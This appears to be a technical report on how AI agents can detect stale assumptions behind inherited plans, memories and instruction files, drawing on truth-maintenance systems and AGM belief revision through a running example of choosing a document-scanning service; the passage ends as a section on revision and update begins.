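# Detecting Stale Assumptions Behind Decisions That AI Agents Inherit

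## What an inherited decision rests on and how its assumptions expire

An inherited decision is a plan, rule, prohibition or verdict that an AI agent acts on but did not reach in its current session. It may have come from a person, another agent, or the same agent in an earlier session. Its assumptions are the conditions its maker took to be true, such as a price, a legal permission or a tool's limit. An assumption is stale when it was true or justified when it was recorded but no longer is. A decision can easily stay in use after its assumptions go stale, because the stored text does not update when the world changes.

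A language model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and some tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to work from, and a new session starts without the text of the old one. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two ways to carry information into a new session: instruction files that people write, called CLAUDE.md, and notes that the model itself writes from corrections and preferences. Agent memory is text or records that someone keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to an agent later.

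An agent can inherit a decision from another agent's plan, its own notes, or a stored verdict. A stored verdict is the recorded outcome of a check, such as "this library passed verification", which spares the agent from repeating the check. Agents also inherit standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories contained at least one of these two files. Ordinary project documents carry decisions too. Amazon said that in one of a series of outages at its retail site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026).

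Decisions are often passed on without their reasons. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives had no stated reason. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found that only 0.9% recorded why the maintainer had added them. He also found that the older an instruction is, the less likely anyone is to delete it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people removed instructions as they went stale. He suggests that maintainers forget what a line was for and then are afraid to remove it. The data are correlational, but they fit this explanation better than the alternatives he tested.

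### The document-service example

Six months ago an agent was choosing a service to turn scanned documents into text. It compared two outside suppliers, A and B, with a tool its organisation already ran in-house, and left a note: "Use service A." It chose A for three reasons. A cost $0.40 per 1,000 pages, compared with $0.90 for B. An agreement allowed the organisation to send the data abroad, where A processes it. The in-house tool could not read handwriting, and many of the documents were handwritten. Today a new session has a batch of pages to process and finds the note.

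The price assumption behind choosing A is that A is cheaper than B, so an agent needs to check both prices. If A now charges $0.60, the recorded price is stale, but the decision still holds because A is still cheaper. If A charges $1.10, B is cheaper, and using A costs $200 more per million pages. If B cuts its price to $0.30, B also becomes cheaper, even though the recorded price for A is still correct.

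The end of the agreement is a different kind of failure, because A's low price cannot make up for it. Each batch sent to A after the agreement ends is a breach, even though A still accepts the pages and returns good text. B can take over only if it processes the data somewhere permitted.

Now suppose that a new version of the in-house tool reads handwriting. A is still cheap, lawful and accurate, but the reason for choosing an outside option is gone, and a better option may be going unused. No error message or unexpected bill will alert anyone to the change.

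The earlier session might have recorded the same limit as a rule: "Do not use the in-house tool for handwritten forms." An outdated prohibition is probably harder to notice than an outdated permission, because an agent that obeys it never tries the option that would show the rule is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at Supabase, a large open-source software project. For 13 days after Supabase's dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, an instruction file still listed React 18 and directed agents to skip React 19 patterns.

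In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran experiments in which an agent inherits a ban that no longer applies. The agent has a one-line memory recording that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and banning its further use. A later record withdraws the ban, but nobody updates the memory. The memory's provenance, the record of which source it came from, is still correct, but that source is no longer the current document. Good provenance therefore doesn't prevent a memory from going stale, though it gives an agent a place to start checking.

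### Stale assumptions and false ones

Perhaps the in-house tool could read handwriting all along, and the agent had tested it with the wrong setting. The assumption was then false from the start, not stale. This may not matter for today's choice of service, but it matters for detection. A stale assumption became false on some date, through an event that someone could have watched for, such as a software release or the end of a contract. An assumption that was always false has no such event, so the only way to find the error is to check the assumption itself. Theories of belief change make a related distinction between revision, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged world, and update, which follows a change in the world.

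Both kinds of error occur in the files that coding agents read. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and estimate that 2.2% were real errors. About 56% of those had been wrong from the start, for example because the file described a planned folder that nobody built, and 44% had gone stale. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them, mostly by older code.

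Some of those rules were statements of intent. One project banned a library and noted that the team was removing it. The code used the library in 132 places when the rule appeared and in 74 at the last count, so the code was moving towards the rule. Conversely, as Xu and Wu point out, a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but records how the code looked when the line was written. When an instruction doesn't match reality, one of them should change, but the wording alone may not show which.

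A checker that looks only for stale assumptions will miss those that were false from the start. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, counted a reference as stale if the named item was in the source code when the instruction file first appeared and is absent now. Their tool discarded names that were absent both times. It flagged stale references in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%). One of them checked 50 flagged items by hand and found that 32 were actually stale, so they treat the percentage as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

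### Lost support and contrary evidence

An agent that reads "A costs $0.40" and acts on it infers that because the price was $0.40 six months ago, it is $0.40 now. The philosopher John Pollock called this step temporal projection, and argued in *Defeasible Reasoning* that no reasoner can do without it. For example, someone comparing two clock towers has to look at one and then the other, assuming that the first clock did not jump in between.

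The presumption weakens with time. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, model this by supposing that a fact changes at a constant rate λ, so the probability that it still holds a time t after the last check is e^(−λt). Suppose, for illustration, that prices change once a year on average, agreements every three years and the limits of the in-house tool every six months. After six months, the probabilities that the three assumptions behind service A still hold are about 0.61, 0.85 and 0.37. If they fail independently, the probability that all three still hold is about 0.19. Merimi and colleagues stress that careful research on the day of the decision cannot remove this risk. Such research shortens the time between the last check and the decision, but not the time between the decision and the action.

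It is a simplification to assume that assumptions expire at a constant rate. An agreement with an end date, for example, expires on that date. In Ghimire and Damian's data, the statements that went stale mostly did so early, after a median of 20 days, perhaps because developers were still reorganising the code. But Ghimire and Damian followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so they had little chance to observe slower failures.

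Pollock calls information that overturns an inference a "defeater" and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the conclusion without giving any reason to believe the opposite. In his example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, a reliable acquaintance, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's claim, which may still be true by luck, but his report is no longer a reason to believe it. The original conclusion therefore stands again.

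An invoice from A at $1.10 rebuts the belief that A costs $0.40. An email announcing that A has revised its price list, without giving any figures, undercuts the belief. The old price was correct in the past, but it is no longer good evidence of the current price, which could even be lower. The agent should therefore look up the price. If it treated the email as a rebuttal, it might switch to B without good reason. If it ignored the email because it contained no new price, it would be relying on a figure it no longer has grounds to believe.

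A decision can still be justified after losing one of its supports. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If the organisation had required same-day results and only A could deliver them, that requirement would have justified choosing A even after the email about prices. Withdrawing a conclusion that is still justified is called over-invalidation.

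### How news of a failure arrives

Sometimes someone announces that an assumption no longer holds. For example, the organisation's lawyers write that the agreement on sending data abroad has ended, and a search for the agreement would find their message because it contains the search terms.

Other news only implies that an assumption has expired. A court might strike down a treaty on which the agreement depends, and the press report might mention neither the agreement nor service A. Merimi and colleagues construct a small example. At 13:05 an assistant picks a restaurant for 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that works at a substation will cut the power from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the announcement mentions neither the restaurant nor the district. The choice was right when the assistant made it but wrong by dinner time, and recognising this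 takes background knowledge of which substation supplies which district.

The connecting facts may also be far apart in time. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that verifies a software library and stores the result. The library depends on a model, which depends on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library, and the agent does so, relying on the stored result. Every record in its memory was accurate when written. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests whether models detect that a memory is no longer valid.

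Finally, an assumption may fail without anyone reporting it. The agreement may expire under its own terms without anyone mentioning it, or an update to the in-house tool may add handwriting support that the release notes leave out. Only a check will then reveal the change, and an agent can misread the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called pyflow whose developers moved a folder of tests in July 2026. The old test command stayed in the instruction file through two later edits. In one run, an agent fixed a bug and used that command to confirm the fix. No tests ran because the folder no longer existed, but the agent had passed the output through a second program and the system reported success. The agent needed two more attempts to verify its work.

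### The steps of detection

Catching a stale decision takes several pieces of work, and the rest of the report follows their order.

1. Record the assumptions together with the decision. A recorded link from a conclusion to what supports it is a justification, and truth-maintenance systems store whole networks of such links.
2. Learn that an assumption has changed, from a notice, from other news or from a check.
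3. Find the decisions that depend on it. The end of the agreement affects the choice of A, and perhaps also a backup plan and a privacy notice that other people wrote.
4. Decide what to re-check. The number of checks an agent can afford before it must act is its verification budget; Nakayashiki's agents inherit six memories and in the main experiments may check two.
5. Revise the decision or keep it.

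Noticing a discrepancy does not guarantee that an agent will act on it. Xu and Wu recorded runs in which an agent pointed out that an instruction file disagreed with the code and then followed the file.

### Why no list of assumptions is complete

The choice of A also depended on A staying in business, on A accepting the organisation's file format, and on the documents being in a language that A can read. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on reasoning from incomplete facts, calls the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. In his example of crossing a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Adding more such conditions makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

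McCarthy's remedy is to state the rule with an open exception, such as "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it." The reasoner then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If the facts do not imply a missing oar, it concludes that the boat is usable. McCarthy called this rule of conjecture circumscription. A new fact can undo its conclusions without contradicting anything already known. For example, McCarthy imagines adding to a river-crossing puzzle that the boat has a leak and that there is a bridge a mile upstream. Both are consistent with the original text, and both upset the plan to row. The leak corresponds to the lapsed agreement in the document-service example. The bridge corresponds to the in-house tool that can now read handwriting, since it may make the boat unnecessary even though the boat still works.

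Any written record therefore includes only some of the assumptions behind a decision. In the system that Merimi and colleagues propose, the model writes down three to eight conditions when it makes a decision, each describing an event that would stop the planned activity. Such conditions are suited to catching obstacles, but they would miss most better options, because a better option doesn't stop the plan. To catch those, an agent also has to record why it rejected the alternatives. For assumptions that nobody thought to write down, it has to reopen the decision itself. McCarthy left his imagined program the same choice. After basing a plan on a conjecture, it could carry out the plan at once or first look for further facts that might require changing it.

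## Truth-maintenance systems: storing reasons with conclusions

If the session that chose service A had stored its three reasons as links that a program could follow, a later session could have automatically worked out what the end of the agreement affects. Programs that store such links date from the 1970s. Jon Doyle called his version a truth-maintenance system, and his 1977 paper, *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described its basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact. When a new justification changes an existing belief, the system rechecks which of the beliefs that depend on it still have support.

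### How Doyle's system labels beliefs

A reasoning program of this kind has two parts, a problem solver and a maintenance system. The problem solver contains the subject knowledge and makes the inferences, for example by comparing two prices. It passes each inference to the maintenance system, which stores it and computes which conclusions the stored inferences currently support. The maintenance system treats a statement such as "A costs less than B" as a symbol without any inner structure, so it could not compare the prices itself. McAllester judged in the 1990 review *Truth Maintenance* that the idea of this independent module was more influential than any particular mechanism inside it.

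The truth-maintenance system keeps a node for each statement and labels it IN if it has a valid justification and OUT if it doesn't. If "sending pages to A is lawful" is OUT, the system has no reason to believe the statement, but that doesn't make it false. "Sending pages to A is unlawful" is a separate node that needs its own justification.

A justification consists of a conclusion and two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. One valid justification makes the conclusion IN. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, which suits plain records such as "both parties signed the agreement".

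The out-list lets the system reason by default. "The agreement is in force" can have "both parties signed it" on its in-list and "the agreement has ended" on its out-list. The conclusion then stands without proof that the agreement has not ended, as long as the network contains no valid reason to believe it has. Doyle uses "assumption" only for a node like this one, which is IN because something else is OUT. This narrower sense fits the document-service example well, since all three reasons for choosing A are old observations that the agent still relies on because it has heard nothing new.

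The choice of A could look like this as a network:

| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| A costs less than B | quotes from A and B are on file | a price has changed |
| The agreement is in force | both parties signed it | the agreement has ended |
| The in-house tool cannot read handwriting | the tool failed a test | a newer version reads handwriting |
| Sending pages to A is lawful | the agreement is in force | (empty) |
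| Use service A | A costs less than B; sending pages to A is lawful; the in-house tool cannot read handwriting | (empty) |
| The privacy notice should name A | use service A | (empty) |
| Someone must choose a service | a batch is waiting | use service A |

At first, the three nodes that describe changes are OUT. "Use service A" is therefore IN, and "someone must choose a service" is OUT.

Now the lawyers write that the agreement has ended. The problem solver adds a justification for that node, and the maintenance system relabels the network:

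1. "The agreement has ended" becomes IN.
2. "The agreement is in force" loses its only valid justification and becomes OUT.
3. "Sending pages to A is lawful" becomes OUT for the same reason, followed by "use service A" and "the privacy notice should name A".
4. "Someone must choose a service" becomes IN, because the node on its out-list is now OUT.

The beliefs about the price and the in-house tool keep their labels, since neither depends on the agreement. The lawyers' message did not mention the privacy notice, but the update reached the notice through the stored links.

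The same network can represent an undercutting defeater, such as the email that announced A's new price list without figures. When the problem solver makes "a price has changed" IN, "A costs less than B" becomes OUT, and the network still contains no claim that B is cheaper.

Suppose the law also permits the transfer when customers have consented, and all the customers in this batch have done so. The problem solver adds a second justification for "sending pages to A is lawful", with "the customers have consented" on its in-list. If this justification was already in place when the agreement ended, relabelling stops at the lawfulness node because that node still has a valid justification, and "use service A" remains IN.

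If the customers consent a week later, the lawfulness node becomes IN again, and so does "use service A". The problem solver doesn't have to repeat the comparison of suppliers, because the old justification is still in the network. But if A raised its price during that week and nobody recorded the change, the decision comes back anyway. An IN label doesn't show when anyone last checked the reasons behind it.

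### Circular support

The rule of keeping any node that has another valid justification fails when reasons run in a circle. Suppose one session writes a plan saying that the document pipeline runs on A, and cites the note "use service A" as the reason. Another session tidies the notes and records the pipeline as a further reason for using A. When the agreement ends, the note loses its original justification, but the plan and the note still support each other, so checking each justification on its own would find nothing wrong.

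Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, meaning that it must not believe a node solely on the basis of a circular chain of justifications (Ben-Eliyahu, 1996). A safe way to enforce this is to clear the labels of everything that depended on the changed node before looking for new support. The program then labels a node IN only if it can justify it from nodes that are already labeled. The note and the plan each need the other to be labeled first, so the program labels neither IN and finally marks both OUT.

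Agents with memory are probably prone to such circles because they write new notes partly from old ones. After a few sessions, a decision may seem to have several reasons that all derive from the decision itself.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

So far the agent has learned directly which assumption failed, but often it learns only that something must be wrong. Suppose it expects a bill of $400 for last month, because A charges $0.40 per 1,000 pages and the page counter recorded a million pages. The actual bill is $1,100. Either a price of $1.10 per 1,000 pages or a true count of 2.75 million pages would explain it.

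The simplest response to a contradiction is chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent step first. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) gives the example of a program that has stored 100 statements and finds a contradiction when it adds one more. It withdraws statement 100 and tries again, then statement 99, and so on, even if the fault lies in statement 3. Dependency-directed backtracking instead follows the justifications from the contradiction to the assumptions that produced it.

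In Doyle's system, the problem solver marks a node as contradictory, in this case "the expected bill differs from the actual bill". When that node becomes IN, the system traces its current support and finds two assumptions in Doyle's sense. One is that A still charges $0.40, which holds unless A's price has changed. The other is that the page counter is right, which holds unless the counter is faulty. The predicted bill doesn't depend on the agreement or the in-house tool's limits, so the search never reaches them.

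The system then picks one assumption to reject. If it picks the old price, it adds a justification for "A's price has changed" that rests partly on the page counter being correct. That makes the old price OUT and removes the contradiction. If someone later finds that the counter was faulty, the new justification fails and the old price becomes IN again.

But the network doesn't show that the price is the better choice. Shapiro says that choosing among the candidates is much less clear than finding them, and describes a system, SNeBR, that simply presents them to the user. The AGM theory of belief revision offers some principles for deciding what to give up. Even without these, the list of candidates is useful to an agent that can check things. The agent can look up A's current price and count the pages in a sample of files, and it has no reason to reread the agreement.

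Storing reasons also avoids repeated work. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) shows this with a puzzle that has three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and requires a long calculation for each value of each unknown. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 repeat earlier work, so a program that keeps its results needs only six.

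### What the labels guarantee

The name "truth maintenance" overstates what these systems do. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name and wrote that his system "does not maintain consistency of beliefs in any important sense." Since the system can't interpret its nodes, "sending pages to A is lawful" and "sending pages to A is unlawful" can both be IN if each has a valid justification. The system reacts only if the problem solver has declared them contradictory.

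What the system does guarantee is a fit between the labels and the recorded justifications. Let S be the nodes and justifications that the problem solver supplies, and E the set of everything that is IN after labelling. Doyle calls E an admissible extension of S if it meets these conditions:

- E contains all of S.
- For every justification in E with in-list I, out-list O and conclusion c, if E contains all of I and nothing from O, then E contains c.
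- E contains no node marked as a contradiction.
- Every member of E has a finite argument from S, in which each step uses a valid justification and relies only on members established earlier.

The condition on justifications prevents over-invalidation, because a conclusion with a valid recorded reason must be in E. The requirement of a finite argument prevents the opposite error, in which a conclusion stays IN after its last independent reason has failed. Both protections depend on the recorded justifications, so the labels will reflect any errors or omissions in them.

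Some networks have several admissible extensions and some have none. Suppose one rule is to use A unless the organisation uses B, and another is to use B unless it uses A. Either choice satisfies both rules, and the justifications do not favour one. A single rule to use A unless the organisation uses A has no solution, since A would be IN exactly when it was OUT. De Kleer notes that loops of this kind can make Doyle's algorithm run forever. The document-service network has exactly one admissible extension, because no chain of reasons in it leads from a node through an out-list and back to that node.

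Doyle showed that a program can check a proposed extension in polynomial time, but he did not know whether it could also construct one that quickly. Deciding whether any extension exists turned out to be NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Doyle also wanted each update to change as few beliefs as possible, but his program only approximated this.

### De Kleer's assumption-based system

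Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, came to truth maintenance through electronic circuits. A program can find a fault in a circuit by assuming that every component works, predicting the measurements, and looking for predictions that clash. It then has to compare several incompatible sets of assumptions, but Doyle's system labels its nodes for only one state of belief at a time and has to relabel the network to switch to another.

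De Kleer's system stores each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. An assumption is a condition that the program takes as given, normally without a stored justification. A set of assumptions is called an environment. A conclusion holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions through the stored justifications. An environment that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood.

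The label of a node is a list of environments that meets four requirements:

- It is sound, meaning that the node really follows from each environment listed.
- It is consistent, so it lists no nogoods.
- It is complete, meaning that every consistent environment in which the node holds contains at least one of those listed.
- It is minimal, so no listed environment contains another.

In the document-service example, the assumptions are the price advantage, the agreement, the customers' consent and the tool limit. Each assumption has a label containing only that assumption, so the label of the price advantage is {price}. Lawfulness follows from either the agreement or the consent, so it has two environments, {agreement} and {consent}.

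"Use service A" follows from the price advantage, lawfulness and the tool limit together. To compute its label, the system takes one environment from each of these three nodes, combines them, and repeats this for every possible selection. Only lawfulness offers a choice, so the result is

{price, agreement, tool limit} and {price, consent, tool limit}.

If someone also recorded that the agreement and the consent together make the transfer lawful, the system would generate {price, agreement, consent, tool limit} as well. The system would then discard this set because it contains both of the smaller ones.

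When an assumption fails, the program only has to check whether the assumptions that remain include one of the listed environments:

| What fails | Assumptions that remain | Does "use service A" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | price, consent, tool limit | Yes |
| Consent | price, agreement, tool limit | Yes |
| Agreement and consent | price, tool limit | No |
| Price | agreement, consent, tool limit | No |
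| Tool limit | price, agreement, consent | No |

The price advantage and the tool limit appear in both environments, so the decision loses its support if either fails. The consent protects it only against the loss of the agreement. If the consent still holds with probability 0.9 and all four assumptions fail independently, the illustrative six-month probabilities used earlier imply that the decision still has support with probability 0.61 (price) × 0.37 (tool limit) × (1 − 0.15 × 0.1) (at least one legal basis), or about 0.22, compared with 0.19 without the consent. The second legal basis adds little because the tool limit is the assumption least likely to hold.

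Nogoods can show an agent, before the agreement ends, that its backup will not work. Suppose A offers its low price only to customers who let it train its software on their pages, and the consent form forbids this. The price and the consent cannot then hold together, so {price, consent} is a nogood. The system removes {price, consent, tool limit} from the label, leaving only the environment that contains the agreement.

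The program can register the end of the agreement in two ways. It can drop the agreement from its current set of assumptions, which is easy to reverse. Or it can declare the agreement contradictory (a "nogood"), which deletes every environment that contains it from every label. De Kleer warns that undoing a nogood may affect every label in the system and take an enormous amount of work. If a condition may return, as when the parties might renew the agreement, it therefore seems better to drop the assumption or to treat the renewed agreement as a new assumption.

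A justification can also go stale. The law might stop accepting consent as a basis for sending data abroad, even though every customer's consent is still on file. De Kleer attaches an extra assumption to any justification the program may need to retract. Here it would be "the law accepts consent". The second environment then becomes {price, consent, law accepts consent, tool limit}, and a change in the law removes its support, as the failure of any other assumption in it would.

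Circular reasons need no special treatment in this system. If the note and the pipeline plan support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both labels stay empty. If the note has an environment, that environment passes to the plan and back to the note, where it adds nothing new, and the update stops.

### What each design costs and which questions it answers

McAllester compared the two approaches by defining one set of operations that most truth-maintenance systems can perform. A user can add a constraint, ask whether a statement follows from a chosen set of assumptions, and ask for the reasons. He did not include out-lists, so he compared de Kleer's system with a simpler relative of Doyle's. The simpler system starts with the chosen assumptions, then keeps marking what follows until nothing changes. This takes time proportional to the total size of the constraints if each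 constraint is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true.

De Kleer's system computes the answers for all sets of assumptions in advance. In McAllester's comparison, it gives the same answers but needs exponential time and space in the worst case. For example, if a decision needs 20 conditions and each has two independent supports, its label contains 2^20 (1,048,576) environments. A network in Doyle's style stores the same information in 41 justifications.

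De Kleer argues that such cases are unusual. He considers his system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods often rule out large groups of environments before the program has to examine them. McAllester agrees that the system is faster in some applications, as long as the labels stay small, because looking up a stored label then takes less time than working through the network again. He is more doubtful about using it to solve puzzles with many constraints. He knew of no demonstration that it could list all the solutions faster than ordinary backtracking.

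McAllester credits de Kleer's design with also finding the minimal sets of assumptions that are enough to support a conclusion. These sets, which make up the conclusion's label, are useful for diagnosing faults and for inherited decisions. An agent that has just learned that the agreement ended needs to know which conclusions to withdraw, and simple relabelling can identify them with little computation. An agent that wants to know beforehand which single failure would overturn the choice of A needs the label, but it could store ordinary justifications and compute a label only for a decision that is about to have serious consequences.

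### What the systems need from their users

Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that developers demonstrated most of these early systems only on toy examples and in small domains because 1980s computers were limited. They name two exceptions, both diagnostic programs: DART, which used a design like Doyle's, and GDE, which used de Kleer's. They suggest that faster computers could make the old algorithms practical on a larger scale. Recent designs for agent memory, including Tether, PACMI and StateGraph, have returned to tracking what each conclusion depends on.

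Faster computers do not help the system detect that something has changed. In the example network, "the agreement has ended" stays OUT until the problem solver adds a reason for it. If the agreement lapses on Friday and nobody reports it, "use service A" is still IN on Monday. In the signing-key case, the system would have used its stored links to withdraw the verdict on the library as soon as the problem solver marked the key as revoked. But some other part of the agent would first have had to recognise that the user's passing remark was about that key.

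In the early systems, the problem solver supplied the justifications by reporting every inference it made. A language model agent reaches its conclusions in free text or in computations that leave no text, so a person or the model itself has to write the justifications as an extra step. Most instructions for coding agents don't give even an informal reason. Shapiro points out that in Doyle's kind of system no logical principle connects a statement to its justifications, and the system will accept whatever it receives. It will therefore keep the choice of A after the agreement ends if the record omits the agreement, and it will withdraw a decision that is still justified if the record omits the customers' consent.

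Free text also makes repeated statements hard to recognize. De Kleer stresses that a statement must have the same node each time it occurs. A program that writes its statements in a fixed format can ensure this, but an agent may record the same decision as "use service A" in one session and "scans go to the cheaper supplier" in another. If these become separate nodes, withdrawing one leaves the other in place.

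An out-list can partly solve the problem of conditions that nobody thought to record. McCarthy's open exception, "unless something prevents it", can be a node on the decision's out-list, such as "something rules out A". If A goes bankrupt, the problem solver can add the bankruptcy as a justification for that node, even though no earlier session listed it. The choice of A then becomes OUT, but only if the problem solver recognises that the bankruptcy rules out A.

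## Belief revision: what to give up when support is withdrawn

When service A sent a bill for $1,100 instead of the expected $400, a truth-maintenance system could trace the conflict to two assumptions, the old price and the page count, but it had no principle for choosing which to give up. Belief revision theory tries to supply one. Its dominant version, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, such as legal codes.

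### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K that contains all its logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of those consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing.

Three operations change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
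- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p without adding its denial.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates contraction with a faulty measuring instrument. Once we learn of the fault, the instrument's readings are no longer reasons for anything, so we have to give up the beliefs that rested on them. In the document-service example, if the agent finds that it tested the in-house tool with the wrong setting, it should contract by giving up the belief that the tool cannot read handwriting. If the tool then reads a handwritten page under the right setting, the agent should revise, because it now has evidence for the opposite.

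Contraction may require giving up other beliefs that imply the unwanted sentence. Suppose an agent believes that the agreement is in force, and that if it is in force, sending pages to A is lawful. To stop believing that sending pages to A is lawful, the agent must give up at least one of these beliefs. AGM's method, partial meet contraction, lists the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected subsets have in common. If the agent's only beliefs were those two sentences, each sentence alone would be such a subset. Selecting one subset would keep its sentence, and selecting both would keep neither.

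The central theorem of AGM is that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six postulates. Revision has six of its own, and most of them correspond to a postulate for contraction:

| Postulate | Contraction | Revision | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its consequences |
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | p ∈ K ∗ p | The requested change happens |
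| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Contraction adds nothing; revision adds no more than expansion would |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | Without a conflict, nothing has to go |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | (none) | Removing p and adding it back restores every original belief |
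| Consistency | (none) | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Revision leaves no contradiction |

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept p, an agent first stops believing that p is false, then adds p to its beliefs.

The success rule is risky for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because the newest claim always overrides any earlier beliefs that conflict with it. Later theorists therefore developed versions of belief revision in which the reasoner may reject a new claim. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, the reasoner has a protected core of beliefs and accepts only claims consistent with it.

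### Entrenchment: what to surrender last

The postulates don't determine which belief to give up. Gärdenfors proposed making that choice with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p. More entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry. A law of nature, for example, usually ranks above a single observation because it explains more.

An agent believes that A charges $0.40 per 1,000 pages and that the page count is right. If A charged the listed price for the pages it processed, the bill shows that these beliefs are not both true. The agent must therefore contract by their conjunction, which means it stops believing that both are true. If the price is less entrenched than the count, the agent gives up the price and keeps the count. If the two are equally entrenched, it gives up both.

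Two of the conditions on the ranking limit how an agent can construct it. Dominance requires p ≤ q whenever p implies q, because the agent can't give up q and keep p. Conjunctiveness requires p ∧ q to rank at least as high as one of its two parts. Probabilities satisfy dominance but usually break conjunctiveness. In the illustrative six-month figures used earlier, the price assumption still holds with probability 0.61 and the agreement with probability 0.85, but the probability that both hold is only about 0.5. Such figures therefore don't form an entrenchment ranking, though an agent can still use them to decide which assumption to suspect.

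A useful belief can also be short-lived. A price used in dozens of calculations may be the first thing to change. As Almeida and Casals note, AGM gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) lists considerations that people actually use: a belief may rank higher because it is more specific, more probable, more recent, of longer standing, or from a higher authority. Recency and long standing favour opposite choices, and for many pairs of beliefs, some of these criteria do not determine which ranks higher.

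### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. It seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, but it fails in the Cleopatra example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only source for that was the novel.

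"She had a son" returns as soon as "she had a child" does because, after the contraction, the reader still believed "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son." That conditional followed from the original beliefs and does not by itself imply that she had a child, so a rule that gives up as little as possible keeps it, even though the reader's only reason to believe it was the novel.

An agent could make the same mistake with permissions. Suppose a brochure says the law allows A to process pages in Japan and Brazil, but the brochure turns out to be unreliable. The lawyers later confirm that the law allows at least one foreign location. Under recovery, the agent would go back to sending pages to both countries.

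Recovery is hard to remove from a theory of logically closed sets. One rule that seems weaker lets a contraction drop only beliefs that help K imply the unwanted sentence, but for closed sets this rule implies recovery. Another proposal, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other.

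A belief base avoids the problem. It lists the beliefs that someone holds independently, and their other beliefs follow from these. In the Cleopatra case, the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Giving up "she had a child" removes both, and adding it back restores neither. A belief that was only derived disappears when its basis does, as in a truth-maintenance system.

### Revision and update

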